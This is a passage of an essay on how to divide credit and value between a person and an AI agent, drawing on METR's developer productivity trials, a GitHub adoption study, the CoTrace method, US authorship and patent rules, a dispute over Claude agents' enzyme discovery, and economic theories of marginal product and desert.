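METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared work with and without AI on tasks that programmers wanted to do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task.

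The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut their time, by 20%. Experts who knew the experiment's design did no better. The 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

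In the running example's terms, the team was worth less than H alone, so the agent's contribution was negative, but the people who had just worked with it thought it was positive. This is perhaps the best argument for experiments, because without one the developers and the experts would have gotten even the sign of the contribution wrong. Counting activity would not have corrected them, because the developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on tasks where they could use AI. The study fixed the tasks before the coin flip, so that extra code was not counted as extra output.

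Recordings of the developers' screens help explain the slowdown. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, one of which was that the developers expected too much of AI. They were free to ignore the tools on any task, and presumably would have done so more often if they had known that the tools were slowing them down. The trial therefore measured the developers' judgment about when to use AI as well as the AI itself.

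The 19% figure comes from a small sample in early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to new projects, unfamiliar code or better models.

### When nobody will work without the agent

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they completed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Despite the larger sample, METR (2026) reported in February that these data were only very weak evidence of how much AI had sped developers up.

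Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the comparison. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip meant doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed.

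Leaving one task out of an experiment can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand, and AI cuts that time by 4%. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of 49%. If the developer withholds the long task from the experiment, the measured saving is 4%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably explains some of the reluctance. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

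The with-and-without comparison requires people who are willing to do the work without the agent, and fewer people are willing as agents become more useful. The method therefore tends to fail where the contribution is largest. METR hopes to recruit enough people with shorter experiments, better pay or tasks that it sets itself. It could also assign each person to work with AI on everything or on nothing. Participants could then no longer hold back particular tasks from the experiment, but even more people might refuse to join.

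Dependence also makes v(H) ambiguous. It could mean what H would produce tomorrow if the agent disappeared, or what H would have produced if agents had never existed. Suppose that after years of working with M, H's output alone falls from 40 to 25. M's leave-one-out contribution rises from 60 to 75, although the team still produces 100. If the developer's pay depended on this score, it would perversely rise because H had become less able to work alone. METR's evidence is about reluctance, not lost skill, so it does not show how large this effect might be.

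### Estimating the missing half

When researchers can't observe work without AI, they can ask people to imagine it. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

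A language model can also supply the estimate. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, and had a model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a similar method to study the engineers who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also expects the method to overstate the gain, because some of the code would have been too much work to write without AI and so would never have been written.

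That last point is about the baseline again. Without the agent, H would not simply do the same work more slowly, but would choose different work. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. Each takes an hour, and AI then halves the time for a pull request:

- The old day's work was four documents and four pull requests. It took eight hours and now takes six, a gain of 33%.
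- The new day's work is four documents and eight pull requests. It takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50%.

The gain in value lies between the gain on the old tasks and the gain on the new tasks. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The gap between these measures widens as AI gets faster. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same engineer with the same tool gains 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

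The past can serve as a baseline too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. That share is a judgment about causes rather than a measurement, and METR considers it very uncertain. Developers already had AI coding tools in the earlier period, so the baseline is work with less AI rather than none. Outsiders would also find the 80% figure hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

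### Which output counts

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also took its baseline from the past. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI coding tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately, so they are no longer a reliable comparison group.

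The tools came in three generations: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on a task. Demirer and colleagues estimated the combined effect of adopting all three on several kinds of output:

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
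| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

On these figures, AI increased commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. In most of them, more new apps have appeared since the middle of 2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. So the agent's contribution can be large, moderate or close to zero, depending on whether v measures code, finished software or use. An employer who pays for software has good reason to prefer measuring finished software or use, but both also depend on many things that neither H nor M controls.

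Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and values below 1 mean that the two are complements. A simplified version of their formula shows how strong an effect this is. Let X be the amount of code and L the amount of human effort, and give them equal weight:

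Y = (½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If X and L both start at 1, output Y is 1. Doubling the code raises Y to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. The equal weights are illustrative, but the ceiling exists with any weights as long as some human effort is necessary.

The same reasoning applies to code at AI companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the code is as good as before and no wordier, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

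Unlike METR's trials, the GitHub study did not assign tools at random. A developer might adopt an agent just when a busy project begins, so the project would explain part of the rise in activity. To limit this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and checked that other, non-AI tools did not produce the same pattern. They had only indirect measures of quality and no data on software that companies build for internal use. They also cannot tell whether people ignore the new apps because the apps are poor or because people haven't found them yet. If people haven't found them yet, the agents' contribution to use will grow over the next few years without any change in the code.

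## The case for describing the AI's role without giving it a share

When a program fails or a proof turns out to be wrong, someone has to explain what happened and put it right. Only H, not M, can take on that duty, however anyone divides the 100. Some writers therefore think that credit should go only to people who can answer for the work, and that these people should describe what the AI did instead of giving it a share.

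An editor can apply this rule without estimating what H or M would have produced alone. The rule is also close to current US law on authors and inventors.

### Why an agent cannot be an author

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that agents that can do research independently do not qualify as authors because they cannot bear moral responsibility for their contributions. Pennock also objects to calling them "scientists". In Pennock's view, people who use such agents have a duty to oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what they contributed, and answer questions and concerns from other scientists and the public.

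The argument is that a byline shows who vouches for a paper as well as who produced it. An agent that did much of the research would belong on the byline if only producing the paper mattered. But while an agent can explain its code when asked, it has no career or reputation of its own to lose if the explanation is false.

Journals list scientists who died before publication, although nobody can question them. A defender of the rule can reply that these scientists were responsible for the work when they did it, and that their living co-authors can answer for it now. This is fair, but it means that the rule depends on what kind of thing an agent is, not on how much the agent did. Pennock's duty of disclosure assumes that agents contribute.

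### What to record instead of a percentage

*From Formulation to Articulation* explains why its two authors, both information theorists, would not state a percentage split between people and AI. They consider the split "extremely difficult to quantify, and also unnecessary". Measuring by time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality or importance can give very different figures. Contributions can also depend on each other. A person's simplification of a problem may let an AI find a lemma that the rest of the person's proof depends on.

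A supporter of Shapley values can answer the complaint that the figures differ by stating what v measures. Dependence between contributions is harder to answer because it raises the same problem as the surplus of 40.

The two researchers instead describe each result in four stages:

| Stage | What the record states |
|---|---|
| Problem | Whether a person posed it, the AI refined it, or the AI originated it |
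| Solution | Whether the AI answered a direct prompt, worked through a long exchange, or ran inside an automated search |
| Verification | Whether the authors, an independent expert, a proof-checking program or nobody checked the reasoning, and separately how anyone certified the computations |
| Writing | Whether the AI led the writing, the authors revised an AI draft, or people led the writing |

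They applied this scheme to 24 recent results. People had posed the problem in every case, but in 11 cases the public account did not show which kind of solution process the researchers had used. A record can replace measurement only if someone keeps it, and many researchers now disclose too little.

One of the 24 results also shows a problem with relying on accountable people. It concerns how much information can pass through a channel that randomly deletes bits. AI agents developed the arguments, reviewed the proofs and drafted the paper. The human author posed the question and steered the project, but wrote afterwards that he did not fully understand the proof. He can correct or withdraw the paper if someone finds an error, but he may not be able to defend every step. *From Formulation to Articulation* treats the result as provisional for this reason.

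In another paper, AI systems produced the proof of the main theorem under the authors' high-level direction, while the authors themselves chose the constructions and questions for an extension of it. An overall percentage would have hidden this difference, which matters to anyone who wants to build on either part.

Many journals already publish records of this kind for people. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, has 14 roles, such as conceptualization, software, and review and editing. Authors can mark a person's part in a role as lead, equal or supporting. In the running example, such a record might list H as the designer and M as the lead on the code, with H supporting. The client would learn whom to ask about the design, but not how much of the 100 came from it.

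AI disclosure statements usually contain less than this. Trattner (2026) points out in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* that journals ask researchers to say that they used AI, but not which choices it shaped. AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, so Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work, which would let others check those choices. A record written afterwards would rely on memory. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and people may be no better at remembering who suggested what.

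### US rules on authors and inventors

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture that his AI system created on its own. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed that a human being must be the original author of a work. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling stands, but the Supreme Court could take up the question in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

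Thaler's case was fairly simple because nobody claimed that a person had made the picture. Jason Allen's is harder. He used the image generator Midjourney extensively to make a picture that won first place in a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register it. Allen has asked a federal court to overturn the refusal, and the case was still pending in July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described it. The court may have to decide how much direction a person must give before the result counts as that person's work.

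Patent law has moved away from such questions of degree. In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office applied a three-part test to people who invent things with AI. As Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains, an inventor had to:

- contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice,
- make a contribution that was "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the full invention, and
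- do more than explain what people in the field already knew.

USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that guidance in November. The office now applies the three-part test only when several people contributed, according to Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. An inventor must be a person who formed a definite and complete idea of the invention. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) reports that the office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment.

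The 2024 test required a rough measurement, because an examiner had to compare the person's part with the whole. Under the 2025 guidance, H's claim to be the inventor depends on who had the idea, not on whether M added 5 or 60 to the value of the program. If M proposed a new method and H only recognised that it was good, it is unclear whether H formed the idea in the required sense. To find out, someone would have to go through the project step by step.

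### Tracing decisions through a conversation

The method that *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* introduces, CoTrace, does this for conversations between people and AI models. CoTrace treats a goal as a desired outcome together with a list of requirements, each small enough to check separately. If the outcome is a plan for a day in Manhattan, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. Language models then analyse the conversation in four steps:

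1. They identify the desired outcomes and split each message into actions, such as making a request or supplying code. They label each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither.
2. They list the requirements and note which actions created, revised or deleted each one.
3. They judge whether an action had a direct connection, an implicit connection or no connection to a requirement, and give it an influence score.
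4. They add up the scores for each party and role.

The last step can be written as

C(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

Here I(a → r) is the influence of action a on requirement r, and the sum runs over all actions that party p performed in role ρ.

A simple list of who said what would leave out the implicit connections. Suppose an AI model drafts a plan with no breaks, and the user then asks for a rest stop. The user created this requirement in response to the AI's draft. The researchers examined a sample of requirements that users had created under the AI's indirect influence. In 60% of them, the user was reacting to a draft or other material from the AI.

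The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the type of task, the models accounted for 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping and 96% to 99% of the execution. They rarely set the overall goal but contributed more to specific requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users. Many of the conversations involved older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the figures for current models may be quite different.

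CoTrace does produce percentages, but each is a share of one stated thing, which partly answers the complaint about unstable figures. Combining them into one share would make the figure unstable again, because it would depend on how each part was weighted, and nothing in the conversation determines which weights are right. Suppose a model did 20% of the goal-shaping and 97% of the execution. Its overall share would be 58.5% if the two counted equally, but 35.4% if goal-shaping counted four times as much.

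The figures also depend on how people and AI systems communicate. In simulations, assistants that could use tools silently created 24.5% of the requirements, while those that had to send a message before using a tool created 42.9%. When the simulated user gave only vague directions, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from about 31% to 70%. These are probably real changes in who made the decisions, not errors in the method.

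But more decisions by the AI did not make the results better. The number of requirements a session produced had almost no correlation with output quality. M's share of the goal-shaping therefore can't be used to determine how much of the 100 is due to M.

CoTrace can change how people see their own part. Ten participants planned trips with an AI model and rated each party's contribution from 1 to 5, before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Their average rating of their own part in the execution fell by 1.8 points, and their rating of the AI's part rose by 0.5. One of them agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions."

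Participants' views on who had shaped the goals changed less consistently. Ratings of their own part moved by 1.0 point on average, but some rose and others fell, so the mean rose by only 0.2. The nearly 2-point revision therefore applies to who carried out the work, not who decided what it should be. The study had only ten participants, so it is weak evidence about people in general. The researchers also acknowledge that some participants may have adjusted their ratings towards the scores on the screen.

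### Measuring the text instead

Earlier methods mostly looked for the AI's part in the finished text. Some detect statistical marks that a model leaves in its writing, and others record who wrote or edited each passage. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) used information theory to calculate a person's share. It compares how surprising a text is to a language model with and without the person's input:

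human share = (information in the text − information left once the input is known) / information in the text

If a text contains 1,000 bits of information, and 700 bits remain once the model has the person's instructions, the person's share is 30%. Detailed instructions raise this share by making the text more predictable.

This definition is precise, but it counts everything in the input as the person's own. If an AI model suggests the thesis of an essay and the student includes it in the next prompt, the measure would credit the thesis to the student, whereas CoTrace could trace it back to the AI.

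Methods that use only the final text can nearly reverse who contributed what. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* contrasts a student who types an essay around the AI's thesis with one who dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the model only as a typist. A detector of AI writing would flag the second student's essay, even though that student made all the decisions. However, CoTrace needs the full conversation, which a teacher or publisher often doesn't have, and it misses any ideas that came up outside it.

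### Responsibility is not the same as contribution

H is responsible for the whole program after delivering it to the client, even though M adds 60 of the 100. A person can be responsible for something they did not make. For example, a ghostwriter may write every sentence of a memoir while the person named on the cover answers for what it says. So even if Pennock is right that an agent cannot be an author, the agent may still have done most of the work.

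*From Formulation to Articulation* discusses two mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI describes as the output of an internal model. People had posed the conjectures but did not substantively rewrite the proofs. Listing only people as authors of such a paper would show readers who is responsible for it, but would mislead anyone who assumed the listed authors had found the proof.

The same confusion could lead employers to overrate H compared with a programmer who works alone, if they treat everything H is responsible for as H's own achievement. A record of roles would help them avoid this, but they could not work out from it how large the correction should be.

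People can also agree on what the record shows and disagree about how to judge the work. In a small test of CoTrace, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants reviewed the same two students' conversations with an AI model. They identified broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student's work a score of 0 and the other left it at 100. They disagreed about how much AI help was acceptable, and a more detailed record would probably not have resolved that.

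The same problem arises when dividing money. Suppose H and M's developer agree that H designed the program, M wrote nearly all the code, and H found and fixed two serious errors. They could still disagree about who should get the surplus of 40.

A defender of records can reply that nobody has to calculate shares, because H will usually pay a subscription fee and keep the rest of the proceeds. This is true when the parties have fixed a price in advance, but parties who have agreed to divide the proceeds according to contribution still have to calculate shares.

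### Did 950 agents make a discovery?

A dispute in biology shows that even a detailed account of who did what may not settle who deserves credit for a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced that Claude agents had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents had been searching for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

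*AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how about 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours and narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes down to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It compared the system with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and submitted the finding for human review. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial system that became the basis of a gene-editing technology.

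The division of labour is fairly clear:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing reverse transcriptases as the test case | Anthropic's scientists |
| Narrowing the candidates and noticing the repeats | Claude agents |
| Showing in the laboratory that the repeats produce short RNAs | Anthropic's scientists |
| Finding out what the system does | Nobody yet |

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues also report, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by examining the DNA directly. They credit the agents with the discovery, but all six listed authors are people. This is consistent with Pennock's rule about authorship.

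Critics objected to the word "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) quotes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery comes when someone works out what the system does. By contrast, Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, considered it a major advance because the AI had worked mostly on its own, but noted that nobody knew what the system was for.

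A percentage cannot settle whether the agents made a discovery, because the two sides disagree about which achievement counts as one. Even if everyone agreed that the agents had done 90% of the work so far, the critics could reply that the work had produced only a promising observation. Those who think that noticing a new pattern is enough could call it a discovery even if the agents' share were only 50%. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) had anticipated a long argument over what counts as a scientific discovery by an AI.

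Philosophers disagree about what a discoverer has to be like. *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, by Duede and Friedman, describes the view that only someone with distinctive mental capacities, such as awareness of their own thinking, can make a discovery. On this view, AI systems lack these capacities, so they can never be discoverers, however much of the work they do. Duede and Friedman reject this condition and argue that discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge. Their account leaves room for AI discoverers, but people could still disagree about whether finding the repeats closed a large enough gap.

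A discovery may also have to be new. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found this pattern. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and he wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies this. If Mestre's team was first, the agents may still have found the pattern independently, but many scientists would call that a rediscovery. The transcripts could show whether the agents looked up his work during the 21 hours, but not what the model had learned before the search began.

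## The case that joint output cannot be divided into contributions

A sceptic can accept every number in the running example and still deny that some part of the 100 is H's product and the rest is M's. Economists had this argument about workers and machines more than a century ago, and most of it also applies to AI agents.

### Clark's natural law

The American economist John Bates Clark thought that each party has its own product and that competition pays each party what it produces. *The Distribution of Wealth* (Clark, 1899) set out to show that a natural law, if it worked without friction, would give "every agent of production the amount of wealth which that agent creates". By "agents" Clark meant labour and capital.

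Clark was responding to Henry George, who had claimed that wages depend on what a man can produce on land that commands no rent. What a lone farmer produces on such land is fairly easy to see. Clark wanted to identify the product of labour everywhere, including in a factory full of machines, so he considered how much output rises when one more worker joins and everything else stays the same. Workers of the same kind are interchangeable, so any of them could be the last to join, and Clark credited each with that increase. Employers keep hiring as long as another worker adds more than the wage, so competition pushes the wage towards the same amount. Clark concluded that, under ideal conditions, the pay of the whole workforce equals its product.

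This was a moral claim as well as an economic one, because Clark thought it showed that markets respect the principle behind property rights. Milton Friedman later stated the principle as "To each what he and the instruments he owns produces". On that principle, M's developer would be entitled to whatever M produces.

### The adding-up problem

If every factor of production earns exactly what it creates, their earnings must add up to total output. The New Palgrave (1987), a dictionary of economics, credits Philip Wicksteed with first stating this problem clearly, in 1894. Wicksteed assumed constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles the output. According to the HET Website, A. W. Flux pointed out in the same year that Wicksteed's result restated a theorem by the mathematician Leonhard Euler.

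Let f(L, A) be the output from L hours of human work and A hours of agent work. Suppose that multiplying both inputs by t multiplies output by tᵏ:

f(tL, tA) = tᵏ f(L, A)

Differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t to 1 gives

L × ∂f/∂L + A × ∂f/∂A = k × f(L, A)

The left side is the total payment if every hour is paid its marginal product. For functions of this kind, that total equals the output only if k is 1, the case of constant returns.

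Take 50 human hours and 200 agent hours. If f is √(LA), output is 100. One more human hour would add about 1 and one more agent hour about 0.25, so the bill is 50 × 1 + 200 × 0.25 = 100. If f is LA/100 instead, output is again 100, but another human hour would add 2 and another agent hour 0.5. Each side is now due the entire output:

| Production function | k | Due to humans | Due to agents | Total due | Output |
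|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(LA) | 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| LA/100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 × (LA)^¼ | ½ | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

In the last row, half the output is left over and belongs to nobody.

*Economic essays* reports that the early critics Hobson and Adriance thought the output credited to the last worker came from all the workers and the equipment together. They concluded that individual contributions could not be separated and that trying to do so would lead to double counting. *Economic essays* replies that Wicksteed had disproved this mathematically. His proof does rule out double counting when returns are constant. But payments can add up to the total, as an equal split always does, without any of them matching what the recipient made.

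Euler's theorem also concerns only small changes. When output is √(LA), removing all the agent hours would cut it from 100 to 0, and so would removing all the human hours. The hourly payments add up to 100, but the losses from removing each side entirely add up to 200. The leave-one-out scores of H and M, 80 and 60, also measure the loss from removing each one entirely, so constant returns alone would not make them add up to total output.

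### Two men lifting cargo

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. Someone who knows only the total weight loaded in a day cannot work out how much each man added to it. Alchian and Demsetz called this team production, in which the output is not a sum of separate outputs, one from each member. In symbols, Z = g(X₁) + h(X₂) describes two people who work side by side without affecting each other. In team production, the extra output from more of X₁ depends on how much X₂ there is:

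∂²Z / ∂X₁∂X₂ ≠ 0

If H and M worked separately in this sense, together they would produce 60. They produce 100, so theirs is team production.

Alchian and Demsetz concluded that a supervisor can watch the men instead of the trucks, and notice who takes more breaks or whose side of the load tilts down. They would let the supervisor keep whatever remains after paying the others, as a reason to watch carefully. This arrangement was how they explained why firms exist. Bengt Holmström later proved a theorem about the limits of motivating a team by sharing out its output.

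The cargo example shows only that each man's contribution cannot be worked out from total output, not that the men made no separate contributions. The difference matters for AI agents because a log can record M's work far more completely than a supervisor could observe a loader's. If sensors showed that one man bore 60 kilograms of a 100-kilogram crate and the other bore 40, we would know who lifted more. But if neither could have lifted the crate alone, it is hard to see why the first man should be credited with 60% of the value of loading it.

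John Stuart Mill had made the stronger claim in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that when labour and nature are both indispensable, it is meaningless to say that one produced so much of the result and the other so much. He compared this to asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty.

One can divide thirty, the product of five and six, between its two factors in several ways. If a missing number counts as 0, the Shapley formula credits each factor with 15. If a missing number counts as 1, which leaves the other unchanged, the formula divides the gain of 29 (from 1 to 30) into 14 for five and 15 for six. Taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, gives five 47% and six 53%. All three calculations are correct, and nothing about the number thirty is a reason to prefer one of them.

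Mill's argument is most convincing when neither party could achieve anything alone. H and M could each produce something alone, so a critic might confine the argument to the surplus of 40. The sceptic can reasonably reply that the program worth 100 need not contain the program worth 40 that H would have written alone, since H may have chosen a different design because M was there. In that case, v(H) = 40 correctly states the value of another program but does not identify any part of the joint one.

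### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen raised a related objection in a 1982 review of a book by the economist Peter Bauer. Bauer held that prosperous people and the resources they own normally produce the incomes those people receive. In the extracts in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014), Sen accepts that marginal products can help people decide how to use additional resources, but he denies that they show which resource produced how much. The view that they do, he writes, "confounds the marginal impact with total contribution".

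The simplified formula based on the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues illustrates the difference. In it, doubling the code with the same human effort raises output only from 1 to 1.21. The formula has constant returns, so payments by marginal product always add up to total output. Before the increase, code and human effort are each due 0.5. Afterwards, human effort is due 1.08 and code only 0.13. These figures are excellent as advice, because the firm should look for more reviewers before it buys more code. As a history of who produced what, they would mean that the AI wrote twice as much code but produced about a quarter as much as before, even though there would be no output at all without code.

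Bauer answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had said only that incomes are normally earned and that it is not obviously unjust for those who produce more to have more. He denied having said that people get their just deserts. He also complained that Sen had not explained how he himself would treat joint production. Sen replied that joint production becomes a central moral issue only for a morality focused on productivity. A utilitarian, for example, could compare ways of dividing output by their effects on people's welfare without first working out who produced what.

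Sen also objected that owning a productive resource is different from being productive. Even if everyone agreed that M had produced exactly 60, M's owner would need a further argument to show that they deserved the 60.

### Does a marginal product show what someone deserves?

Justice Everywhere (2019), a blog on political philosophy, summarises a "just deserts" theory on which each person's income in a competitive market reflects the value of what that person contributed. The philosopher Heath, in *On the Very Idea of a Just Wage*, calls this a "cockroach idea" because it keeps coming back however often people refute it. Heath was surprised that the economist Gregory Mankiw used it to defend income inequality, because he thought economists had decisively rejected it in the early 20th century. HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution* quotes a 1955 plea by the economist Fritz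 Machlup: "Please forget or disregard what John Bates Clark wrote about marginal productivity."

Heath defends market wages on the narrower ground that they channel labour to its best use, as prices do with any other resource. An employer can therefore have a good reason to pay more for a scarce skill without believing that the people who have it created more.

*Desert and Economic Interdependence* (Behrle, 2025) also rejects the inference from marginal products to large differences in what people deserve, but it only partly supports the sceptics, because it allows that contributions can be measured in some sense. Suppose a worker's marginal product is one chair. Behrle agrees with Sen that there may be no chair that this worker built. The one-chair difference can still measure how important the worker was as a partial cause of the output, and philosophers have proposed several measures of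 this kind since Sen wrote. Where two inputs are both necessary, Behrle is willing to say that each contributed the whole output, since one party's share of responsibility does not have to shrink when another's grows. On this view, scores of 80 for H and 60 for M are an acceptable answer to the question of how much difference each made. The difficulty arises when H and M have to divide 100 in money, because a larger payment to one leaves less for the other.

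Behrle's own objection to desert starts from a principle that defenders of desert accept, that people can deserve something because of a fact only to the extent that the fact is about them. Suppose 100 workers build a magical house of mud and thatch that multiplies whatever they put inside by 100. Each brings a little material, and no single worker was needed to build it. Then 99 workers put in one bushel of wheat each, and the last, who is more productive, puts in ten. They take out 10,900 bushels.

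The last worker's marginal product is 1,000 bushels and everyone else's is 100. These add up to exactly 10,900, so there is no adding-up problem. But nobody gets credit for the house, because no single worker made a difference to it. Without the house, the last worker would have had ten bushels instead of 1,000. Behrle concludes that the workers' rewards should be less unequal than ten to one.

Behrle thinks real economies work much like this. An investment analyst's spreadsheets are valuable only because other people run power stations, payment systems and transport. The spreadsheets would lose their value if any of these groups stopped working, but almost no individual's absence would have that effect. So the analyst's marginal product is large, but it mostly reflects what other people do.

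Behrle thinks averaging over orders of arrival does not help. The Shapley value would require knowing what the analyst would add as the first person in the economy, when there would be no investment banks. A similar problem can arise in a small team. If H spent the whole project reviewing M's code, H would have had nothing to review without M. The figure v(H) = 40 is for H writing code, which is a different job.

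Behrle argues against the claim that some workers deserve much more than others, so people may still deserve something for contributing. The argument is also weaker when applied to H and M, who each make a large difference to what the other adds, than it would be in a dispute with the many people whose writing trained M.

### Contract, bargaining and price

If there are no separate contributions to pay for, people must be dividing money on some other basis, and sceptics can point out that they mostly do it by agreement. Napoletano, in *Desert or dignity?*, even doubts that anyone can deserve income from employment.

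Ellerman (2025), in *Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property*, stresses that one party legally owns all of a firm's output and owes all of its costs, so the product is not divided into shares. Employees never own any part of the product, and they receive their wages even if an accident destroys it. Contracts determine who the owner is. In the 1950s, for example, Chrysler owned a Detroit factory that made car bodies but leased it to Packard, a rival carmaker. Packard therefore had the rights to what the factory produced, and Chrysler was merely one of its suppliers.

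The same is true of H and M. If H rents M for 5, H owns a program worth 100 and keeps 95. If M's developer hires H for 50 instead, the developer owns the program and keeps 50, less the cost of running M. The work could be the same in both cases.

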